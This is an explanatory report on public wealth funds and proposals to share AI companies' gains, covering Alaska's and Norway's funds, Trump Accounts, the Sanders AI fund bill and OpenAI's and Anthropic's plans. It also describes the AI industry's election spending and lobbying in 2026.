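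The Alaska Permanent Fund sent $3.8 billion to the state in the last financial year, about two thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). A $1,000 dividend for nearly 600,000 people takes about a sixth of that amount. Two years earlier, the dividend took a quarter of the draw (Alaska Public Media, *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount*, 2024).

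Different groups pay for different ways of closing the gap. A family of four loses 11,200 dollars if the dividend is 1,000 dollars instead of 3,800. That is 19 per cent of an income of 60,000 dollars but under 2 per cent of an income of 600,000. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, makes this case in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026). Oil companies would pay if the state raised their taxes instead, but voters rejected a proposed increase in 2020 after the companies financed the campaign against it.

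### Did the dividend protect the fund?

Alaska's record gives Hammond's theory some support. In 1999, when oil was also cheap, the state held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83 per cent voted no. Legislators did not change the formula for another seventeen years. During that time the fund grew large enough to replace much of the lost oil revenue.

The evidence since 2016 fits the theory less well. The dividend helped Mike Dunleavy win the governorship in 2018 on a promise to pay it in full, but legislators still set it below the formula amount almost every year. People also defended the cheque rather than the savings. Paying 3,800 dollars in 2026 instead of 1,000 would have cost about 1.7 billion more, and without new taxes or spending cuts that money would have had to come from the fund.

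Other rules have protected the savings more reliably. The constitution bars the legislature from spending the principal, and the 5 per cent limit, although only an ordinary law, has restrained the yearly draw. The division between principal and earnings is a weak point. The legislature is supposed to move some earnings into the principal each year to keep up with inflation. According to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026), it has not done so for two years running, which leaves more of the fund for a simple majority to spend.

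### Norway's spending rule

Norway's oil fund, at roughly 2 trillion dollars, is far larger than Alaska's, but it has never paid a dividend. The finance ministry owns it for the public, and a unit of the central bank invests it. Since 1996 the state has deposited its net income from oil and gas, which comes from taxes, its own stakes in the fields and dividends from the energy company Equinor. Money can leave the fund only when parliament votes to transfer it to the national budget.

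Under Norway's spending rule, which parliament accepted in 2001, governments should over time spend no more than the fund's expected return above inflation. They put the expected return at 4 per cent a year and lowered it to 3 per cent in 2017. Three per cent of 2 trillion dollars is 60 billion a year, or nearly 11,000 dollars for every Norwegian. The money reaches the public as services and pays for around a quarter of the government's budget.

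The rule is a political agreement that any majority could drop, and it lets governments spend more in a recession, as they did in 2020. It has lasted partly because the main parties support it. The fund has also grown so fast that governments could usually increase spending while keeping to 3 per cent of it, so the rule has not faced a test as hard as Alaska's after 2014.

Two other restrictions make the fund less useful to politicians. It may invest only abroad, so a minister cannot use it to rescue a Norwegian employer, and it may hold no more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any company. It owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Because it mostly follows an index and manages its investments in-house, running it costs about 0.04 per cent of its assets a year, or 800 million dollars. Mexico's pension companies collect more than three times as much in fees for managing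 about a quarter as much money.

These rules have not kept politics out of the fund's decisions. An ethics council advises the central bank on which companies to exclude, and in 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar and several Israeli banks over the war in Gaza. The American government objected. That November parliament suspended the exclusions while a commission reviewed them, partly because ministers feared that the rules would force the fund to sell large American technology companies.

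### Canada's legal insulation

Canada relies more on law to insulate its fund from politics. Its parliament created the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board in 1997 to invest compulsory pension contributions, and the board now manages more than 700 billion Canadian dollars. The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford University, calls it perhaps the clearest example of such insulation. An independent process selects the directors for their expertise, and the directors, not ministers, appoint the managers and set investment policy. The fund's assets are legally separate from the government's. Changing the governing law requires the approval of the federal parliament and two thirds of the provinces, representing two thirds of the population.

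It is therefore hard for ministers to raid the fund, but also hard for anyone to cut its costs. Since 2006 the board has picked its own investments instead of following an index, and it now employs about 2,000 people. According to its 2024 annual report, it trailed its benchmark over that period. The managers of an independent public fund can become incumbents too, even though the fund has no shareholders.

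The United States once avoided the problem by owning no shares. The Social Security Act of 1935 would have built up a large reserve, and officials debated whether to invest it in private companies. The Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers objected, and some New Deal supporters were also uneasy about giving politicians control of so much money. Congress restricted the reserve to government bonds, and within four years it had largely abandoned the plan to build a large one.

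### Why Sweden's funds had more enemies

Oil explains part of the difference. Alaska and Norway were selling access to something the public already owned, so no shareholder had to give up shares. Norway also taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, but an oil field cannot move abroad. The Hoover Institution argues that AI is different because its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate. Meidner's plan would have reduced the return on new investment as well as old. In the example of the company with capital of 1,000, it would have cut the yearly growth of the owners' capital from 5 per cent to 3. A single levy on existing shares, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed for AI companies, would not reduce the return on new investment, provided investors believed it would not be repeated.

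The source of the money cannot be the whole explanation, though. The five wage-earner funds of 1983 bought shares at market prices with tax money, and employers still campaigned against them to the end. Sweden had also had another public fund that bought shares, the Fourth AP Fund, since 1973. By Ikebe's account it was much larger than the five funds combined, but it never faced a comparable campaign, and the government that abolished the wage-earner funds kept it.

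The employers seem to have objected most to giving unions a collective vote. In 1976 a group working for them had proposed its own voluntary profit-sharing scheme, which gave shares to individual workers. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank plans for sharing the income from very advanced AI by how much control over capital they give citizens. Cash payments give the least, a state fund gives more, and shares in each person's name usually give more still. But they add that a democratic fund might give citizens more control than scattered individual shares if it used its votes aggressively.

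Norway's fund votes its shares, but its stake in each company is small, so it can rarely decide the outcome. In November 2025 it voted against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth up to a trillion dollars, and the other shareholders approved the package.

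## Plans to share AI gains and who would manage the money

Norway's fund owns a small part of each company it invests in, whereas Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a fund that would own half of every large American AI company. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also wants a public fund but has not settled who would pay for it. Its rival Anthropic prefers accounts in each person's name, and President Donald Trump has talked about a public stake without explaining how it would work. Of the American plans, only Trump Accounts, which hold shares for children, are already operating.

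### Trump Accounts

Trump signed the law creating the accounts on 4 July 2025, and families could start contributing a year later. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one. The Treasury offers a one-time $1,000 deposit to citizens born from 2025 through 2028. Relatives, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year, and gifts from charities and governments do not count towards that limit.

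The money must go into a fund that tracks an index of mainly American companies, such as the S&P 500, and the fund may charge no more than 0.1 per cent a year. The Treasury chose the bank BNY and the share-trading company Robinhood to run the first accounts, and families can later move to another provider. The child owns the account but cannot withdraw money until the year they turn 18. After that, the ordinary rules for American retirement accounts apply, so early withdrawals are usually subject to income tax and a 10 per cent penalty, with exceptions such as college costs. The index fund's managers vote the shares.

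The fee is very low by pension standards. If investments return 5 per cent a year above inflation, $1,000 grows over 18 years to about $2,407 with no fee and $2,366 with the maximum fee. At present balances, the funds can collect at most about $9 million a year in fees, compared with the $2.8 billion that Mexico's pension companies collect.

Nearly 70 million Trump Accounts existed on 1 December 2026, more than 60 million of them opened automatically by the government, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). About 27 million held a little over $9 billion in all, and the other 43 million or so were empty. Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026) reports that friends and relatives had paid in just over $1 billion. The $1,000 deposits make up about $1.7 billion. Most of the rest must have come from the computer billionaire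 Michael Dell and his wife Susan, who promised $6.25 billion, or $250 for each of 25 million children aged ten or under outside the richest districts.

Children whose accounts are opened automatically do not get the $1,000 until a parent claims the account and asks for the deposit. EconoTimes cites a Wall Street Journal calculation that about 1.7 million children had received the money, roughly a quarter of those eligible. On that estimate, parents have yet to claim about $5 billion of public money. In a September survey by Commonwealth, an American non-profit, 55 per cent of eligible parents had heard of the accounts and 5 per cent had opened one. Pension savers mostly stay with the default, and the default for a newborn American is an account without the deposit.

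Wealthier families can also add far more to their children's accounts. At the same 5 per cent return, a child who gets only the $1,000 would have about $2,400 at 18, while one whose relatives also put in $5,000 every year would have about $143,000. Growiec and colleagues warned that universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could accumulate holdings, which Trump Accounts allow.

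Donors have begun to promise shares as well as cash. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, will join Musk in giving two of its shares to every active account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026). Under the index-fund rule, someone will have to sell those shares first unless the government makes an exception, so the children will own part of an index fund rather than SpaceX stock.

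Brad Gerstner, an investor who campaigned for the accounts before they became law, wants AI companies and their founders to share their gains through voluntary gifts of this kind. Gifts require no new tax and do not force owners to give up shares, but the donors decide how much to give. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion. A gift of 1 per cent of the company's shares at that valuation would provide about $120 for each of the 70 million accounts.

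### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. The official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the shares of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. The definition covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services. Companies would have to pay the tax in shares 90 days after the law passed. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them, so that the public owned half of the AI business only.

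The shares would go into a trust fund at the Treasury under a seven-member commission. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. One seat each would go to labour, an expert in managing large funds and an AI safety specialist. The commission would vote the shares, and its mandate would cover worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment as well as the fund's finances.

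*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates the fund's value from share prices in June. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is $1,020 each for about 343 million Americans. People would receive the full amount only if all the money went on cheques, but the bill also allows the government to spend it on health care, education and housing.

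The summary includes no estimate of the cost of managing the fund. The cost would be 2.8 billion dollars a year at the 0.04 per cent that Norway's fund spends, or 37 billion at the 0.53 per cent that Mexican pension companies charge.

The source of cash for the payments is less clear. To raise 350 billion a year from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out 700 billion, because the private owners of the other half would receive the same amount. Young AI companies seldom pay dividends, so the commission would probably have to sell shares. If its half of the companies is worth 7 trillion, it would have to sell a twentieth of its holding each year. After ten years, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent, and the public would lose votes accordingly.

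Norway's government plans on a return of 3 per cent a year above inflation. If AI shares earned only that, paying out 5 per cent a year would shrink the fund by about a third over twenty years, after inflation. The shares could do much better, as Sanders expects.

The bill has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again.

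### OpenAI's fund and Trump's public stake

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. According to the text quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would hold long-term investments in both AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to finance it. The proposal does not name a manager, set a fee or explain who would vote the shares.

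Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier suggested a source of money. As Gardels reports, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. If a company issued new shares for this purpose and the fund kept them all, after n years the fund would own

1 − (1 − 0.025)^n

of the company. That is about 22 per cent after ten years, 40 per cent after twenty and half after twenty-seven. Rudolf Meidner's plan for Sweden would have taken thirty-five years to reach 49 per cent of a company with a 10 per cent profit rate. Altman's levy would also have reached companies that made no profit, because it depended on their market value.

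OpenAI has not included that levy in its proposal. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory". By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing who would receive research grants.

Trump took up the idea of public ownership on 5 June, when he told reporters that he wanted "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Four weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 per cent of the company and hoped other AI companies would do the same. The shares might go into Trump Accounts or another vehicle for households. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

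At the June valuation, 5 per cent of OpenAI was worth $42.5 billion, or about $124 for each American. If a fund held the shares and paid out 5 per cent of their value each year, each person would receive about $6 a year. For households to notice the money, several companies would have to give far larger stakes or grow enormously.

The American government already owns shares in companies. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted about 26.7 billion dollars across 30 deals. No budget document listed these deals, and no watchdog oversaw them. In one of the largest gains, Intel's shares rose by nearly 400 per cent in the year after the government took 9.9 per cent of the company, according to Axios. But citizens have no individual claim on that gain and cannot easily check what the government owns on their behalf.

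### Anthropic's accounts for adults

Anthropic (2026) published an economic framework in June that ties each policy to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent unemployment, the framework would make accounts like those for children permanent and open them to adults. Young people starting work and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI would get accounts first, and eventually every working-age adult would have one. People could withdraw money to retrain or move house. The government could fund the accounts partly with equity in AI companies.

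Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* criticizes the existing accounts because they can hold only index funds, not a stake in AI companies. This is slightly too strong, because an S&P 500 fund holds Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. But it could not hold companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private when the policy was written. Anthropic's framework does not discuss who would manage the accounts, what the managers would charge or who would vote any AI shares.

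Anthropic concedes that accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. If a 30-year-old received $1,000 now and it earned 5 per cent a year above inflation, it would be worth about $5,500 at 65. To withdraw $10,000 a year at that age, at 5 per cent of the balance, the same person would need a deposit of about $36,000 now. Letting people withdraw money for retraining would make the accounts more useful to unemployed people but leave less for later, and legislators in Chile and Peru found it hard to stop allowing withdrawals once they had started.

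The summary of the Sanders bill cites Anthropic as a supporter of sovereign wealth funds with AI stakes, which overstates its position. The phrase comes from Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a list of other people's ideas that the company said did not necessarily reflect its own views. Anthropic's 2026 framework mentions such funds and basic income as options if unemployment rises above any historical peak, but the company says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

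*Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) also proposes accounts for adults, which would give them a stake in technology shares. Neither plan for adults has become law.

### Taxes and cash payments

A basic income paid from taxes on capital would leave the shares with their present owners. In one case the effect on inequality is the same as that of a public fund. Suppose AI and robots can do all essential work, so that all income comes from capital, and that the government taxes this income at a rate τ and divides the proceeds equally. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, if all the capital has domestic owners, the spread of incomes around the average is then

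spread after tax = (1 − τ) × spread before tax

A 40 per cent tax would narrow the spread by 40 per cent, and so would a fund that owned 40 per cent of all capital and paid everyone an equal share of its earnings.

A fund needs someone to manage its assets and vote its shares. Taxing capital income and paying out the proceeds avoids this, but the government must collect the tax every year from owners who may hide income or move it abroad. A fund's payments also rise automatically with the value of its assets, whereas a tax-funded payment grows only if the law says so. For example, if ten people share the proceeds of a 30 per cent tax on capital income of 1,000, each receives 30. If capital income then doubles, a payment indexed to it rises to 60, while a fixed payment stays at 30 and the owners can press for a lower tax.

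One proposal is to tax tokens, the small units in which developers measure the text and other output of AI models. In the short run, a token tax could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax would, because ownership of AI services is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. But Growiec and colleagues expect the income from AI to end up with the owners of chips and robots in the long run. If it does, a token tax would raise less and less money, while a tax on chips, robots or capital income would keep its base.

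Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia whose work Anthropic summarised in its 2025 list, arrive at a similar order through different reasoning. They favour considering a token tax while people are the main customers for AI, and taxes on computing hardware if AI systems become the main users of the economy's resources. They accept that taxing hardware would discourage companies from building it. Anthropic said these taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue.

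Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested paying for a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Higher taxes on capital might be necessary even without a basic income, since the United States taxes wages more heavily than profits. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes a rise in capital's share of income among its scenarios for the federal debt.

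Trials of basic income have generally found that people work only slightly less and feel more secure, according to Growiec and colleagues. No country has yet adopted a basic income permanently. The trials were too small to show what would happen to prices or investment if a government taxed capital heavily enough to support everybody.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | Source of money | Owner of the assets | Manager and fee | Who votes the shares | What a person receives | Status |
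|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump Accounts | Treasury, families, employers, donors | The child | Private firms; fund fee of at most 0.1% a year | Index fund managers | An account to use from 18 | Operating |
| Gerstner's share gifts | Companies and founders who volunteer | The child | As for Trump Accounts | Depends on whether the shares stay in the account | An extra deposit | Voluntary; SpaceX and Musk have pledged shares |
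| Sanders's fund | Half the shares of large AI companies | A federal trust fund | Commission of seven; no fee given | The commission | About $1,000 a year | Bill not passed; lapses in January 2027 |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not decided | A public fund | Not decided | Not decided | Possibly cash from the fund's returns | Proposal |
| Trump's public stake | Shares from AI companies, perhaps 5% | The government or households | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | Very preliminary talks in July 2026 |
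| Anthropic's accounts | Public money and AI company equity | Each adult or child | Not decided | Not decided | An account, open early for retraining | Proposal |
| Basic income from new taxes | Taxes on capital, chips or AI use | Present owners | The tax authority; no fund to manage | Present owners | Regular cash | Proposal; no permanent scheme anywhere |

### What the shares are worth

Nobody knows what the AI companies are worth, and a public fund might take its shares at the top of a boom. Sanders's levy partly avoids this problem by taking half of the shares, which doesn't require an agreed price as a cash tax on a private company's value would. But the fund would still need valuations to pay out 5 per cent of its market value each year, and some of its companies may have no market price.

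The headline figures depend on share prices. If AI shares fell by a quarter, the yearly payment under the Sanders bill would fall from $1,020 to about $765. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear such losses. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, so the government could not lose money it had spent. But people who relied on the payment would lose part of their income.

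The levy might also lower the share price. A commission that must weigh worker welfare and the environment might reject profitable plans, and private investors would pay less for the other half of a company run that way. Supporters can answer that some of those plans would have harmed other people, so a lower share price would not always mean the country was poorer.

### Would companies and investors leave?

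A one-time levy on existing companies need not discourage new investment, but the Sanders levy would also apply to companies that qualify later. A start-up would lose half of its shares when its annual AI sales reached $200 million, and its investors would know this from the start. If they would otherwise expect a stake to be worth $100 after success, they would expect $50, so some would invest elsewhere or found the company abroad. A company just below the threshold would also have a strong reason to stay below it.

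To stop established companies from leaving, the bill would still tax a company that moved its legal home abroad if people in the United States continued to manage it or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. This would cover companies that move only on paper, but it would do little about new companies that investors start abroad.

Growiec and colleagues describe a different defence against companies moving abroad, proposed by Garman in 2025. Each company's contribution to a universal basic capital fund would depend on its sales inside the country, so moving its headquarters would not reduce it. A company could avoid contributing only by giving up its customers there. Growiec and colleagues also note that spreading ownership may spare a government from imposing very high capital taxes later, which would give owners a stronger reason to leave. All of these schemes would work better if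 several countries adopted them together, but no agreement to do so exists.

### Putting the public's money into one industry

Futurism criticised OpenAI for proposing to tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts instead of expanding unemployment insurance or basic income. The objection applies most strongly to the Sanders fund, which would hold only AI companies. Trump Accounts spread money across hundreds of firms, although many of the largest also depend on AI.

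One reply is that concentration is useful as insurance. Korinek and Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues survey, argue that owning part of the AI companies protects people against uncertainty about how far AI will advance. If AI replaces a translator, the translator's shares in those companies should rise as the wages disappear. If AI advances less than expected, the shares fall but the translator keeps the job.

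AI shares fail as insurance against job loss if they crash and take the rest of the economy with them, since people would lose their jobs and their payments together. They also fail if AI replaces workers but competition drives down the profits of the companies that make it, leaving the gains with the owners of chips, power plants and land. A broad fund like the one OpenAI describes would also invest in many of those owners, but it would gain less if the AI companies turn out to be the winners. Unemployment insurance helps in both cases because it pays people who lose work, regardless of whose profits have risen.

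### One government as owner and regulator

In July the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and Axios pointed out that a stake in the company would give the government a financial interest in that decision. Delaying a dangerous model could lower the value of the public's shares. Companies without a government shareholder could also suspect regulators of favouring those that had one. Giving the public an equal stake in every large AI company would remove most of the concern about favouritism, but it would worsen the conflict of interest because the value of the public's shares would then depend on the whole industry.

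Governments can reduce the conflict by keeping the shares away from the officials who regulate the companies. Putting the shares in individual accounts would separate them most completely, although the millions of account holders would still be voters who benefit from high share prices. Norway's limit on voting shares and Canada's independent investment board serve a similar purpose. Non-voting shares would also prevent officials from running the companies, but a delay would cost the owner just as much.

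Sanders wants the commission to regulate AI companies as an owner. His office says the public must be able to slow AI down, and the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. With half the votes, it could act faster than Congress and see inside the companies. But it would also be responsible for a payment of about $1,000 to every American, and that payment might shrink if the commission slowed the companies down for safety.

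## How AI companies and their investors influence the debate

Sanders's bill would take half of every large American company's AI business, so the current owners have a strong reason to oppose it. Some of them have already spent more on the 2026 elections than the AI industry had ever spent before. So far they have fought mostly over safety rules and state laws, and much less over who should receive the gains from AI.

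### Who profits from the present rules

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies rent out the computers that run the models, and Nvidia sells most of the chips. Nvidia earned about $120 billion in profit in its financial year to January 2026, more than forty times what Mexico's pension companies collect in fees. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, own shares in many developers.

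Chilean law requires people to pay into an AFP, but customers of AI companies choose to pay, so no government could end OpenAI's business just by repealing a rule. AI companies benefit from present law mostly because it places no special burdens on them. The United States has no levy on AI shares and no token tax, and it taxes profits more lightly than wages. AI companies can protect themselves by blocking new laws, which is usually easier in Congress than passing them.

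The firms that manage index funds have interests closer to those of the pension companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and others hold AI shares on behalf of savers and charge a small percentage of the shares' value. Investment accounts for every citizen would bring them customers, while a public fund that managed its own money, as Norway's does, might bring them none. They have mostly stayed out of the AI industry's election campaigns. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which uses federal election filings to profile the industry's largest political network, lists none of them among the top donors.

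### What savers own

AI companies could have structural power if politicians feared that the companies would invest less or that their share prices would fall. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, describes two ways AI may be supporting the American economy. Companies are spending heavily on data centres and equipment, and people whose shares have risen are spending some of their gains.

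Thompson, in *How AI Conquered the US Economy*, reported that spending on AI had outpaced the growth in consumer spending in one quarter of 2025, and argued that American growth would be meagre without that spending. But investment figures can overstate how much the economy depends on AI, because chips made in Taiwan count as American investment without adding to American output.

The stock market depends heavily on AI too. Thompson estimated that AI companies accounted for about 60 per cent of its growth over two years. In late 2025 JPMorgan counted 30 AI-linked companies that made up roughly 44 per cent of the S&P 500.

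The median workplace retirement account at Vanguard held about $38,000 at the end of 2024. Suppose half of it is in an S&P 500 fund and AI companies make up 40 per cent of the index. The saver then owns about $7,600 of AI shares. If those shares lost half their value, the saver would lose $3,800, or a tenth of the account.

Sanders's levy would cost the median saver at most the same $3,800, leaving aside any effect on the price of the remaining shares. The real figure would be lower, because the levy would not apply to the non-AI parts of Microsoft and other firms. If the public fund paid everyone $1,020 a year, the median saver would recover the loss in less than four years. A saver with an average balance could lose up to $14,800 and would need more than fourteen years to recover it. Nearly half of American families had no retirement account in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, and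 they would lose nothing.

Opponents of a levy could therefore truthfully say it would reduce people's retirement savings, though most people would lose little. It is hard to tell whether fear of a market fall has already stopped any such measure, because Congress has not come close to passing one.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the industry's election money has gone through super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. It wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would take the same approach as David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, who favoured leaving companies alone.

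The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future's committees, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. These donations made up $75 million of the $80.8 million the committees reported raising.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded its parent organisation, Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred the first $20 million from use in federal elections. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million in July, it said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Such gifts can still help a campaign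 indirectly by paying for work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The company has also set up a committee that gives to candidates of both parties, funded by voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

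The networks say they have raised much more than they report in their election filings. Leading the Future's self-reported total comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and Public First's comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The filed figures come from Citation Needed's *Networks*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
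|---|---|---|
| Total it said it had raised | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) |
| Receipts its super PACs had reported by July 2026 | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Spent on races by July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Share spent supporting Democrats | 29% | 75% |
| Share spent supporting Republicans | 38% | 23% |
| Share spent opposing Democrats | 33% | None |

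The networks' own totals include affiliated groups that do not report their donors. Public First's super PACs had spent more than twice what they had reported raising, so most of the money presumably came from the parent non-profit. Leading the Future has its own non-profit, Build American AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

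### What the election money bought

The two networks backed opposite sides in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but as Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation in Bores's place. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

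After that race the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance observers told The Intercept that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In a September CNN poll, more than 75 per cent of people had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

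Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election race, and its candidate lost. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). In a Florida House race, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, who won, while Public First spent more than three times as much on the Republican.

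AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress across the whole cycle, and $50.2 million of it helped Democrats (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). The lean towards Democrats came largely from Public First's support for Bores, and the money spent against him counts as helping his Democratic rivals.

The groups may still claim high success rates. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which was the model for Leading the Future, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so its success rate would be just as uninformative.

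Whether the candidates won or lost does not prove whether the money had an effect. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in November, including some whom Public First supported, but Democrats did well nearly everywhere, which explains that pattern better than the candidates' views on AI do. Still, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats, and according to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election day, so the industry's support may have lost some candidates votes.

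Political money can also work through fear, because a legislator who expects millions in hostile advertising may never propose a bill. In 2024, Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of cryptocurrency, and he lost. The following year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted, although the law also had the president's support. In 2026, the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, and he won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, concludes that legislators now have much less reason to fear such spending.

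Some of the people paying for the campaign have also had doubts. In June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the company had never given to a super PAC and that Brockman's donations were personal. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported that employees were not satisfied and pressed Brockman to back down, as internal messages showed. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that he told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

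### The campaign against state AI laws

Lobbying in Washington costs much less than elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024, according to their reports to Congress. Meta spent more than $26 million, but its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI. These sums leave out lobbying in the states, which have passed most American AI laws.

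In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Technology companies and investors supported the limit on state laws, including the National Venture Capital Association, which endorsed it in a letter that year. The industry argues that a small company cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. The House text covered taxes aimed specifically at AI as well as safety requirements, so it could have prevented a state from adopting a token tax.

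State attorneys general and governors from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A later attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the industry got a weaker measure from the president than the one Congress had refused.

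By the summer of 2026 the push for a national law that suited the industry was still failing, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, responded by persuading several states to pass similar laws that Congress could later copy, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI would still get fairly uniform rules, but it had to accept stricter ones. The Illinois law requires outside audits of AI developers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had often criticised OpenAI, said he was pleasantly surprised that the company endorsed it.

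In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI had previously declined to support some of these bills, and Lehane said the company reconsidered because of a recent jump in what AI can do. AI's unpopularity before an election may also have influenced the decision, but either explanation would lead to the same endorsements.

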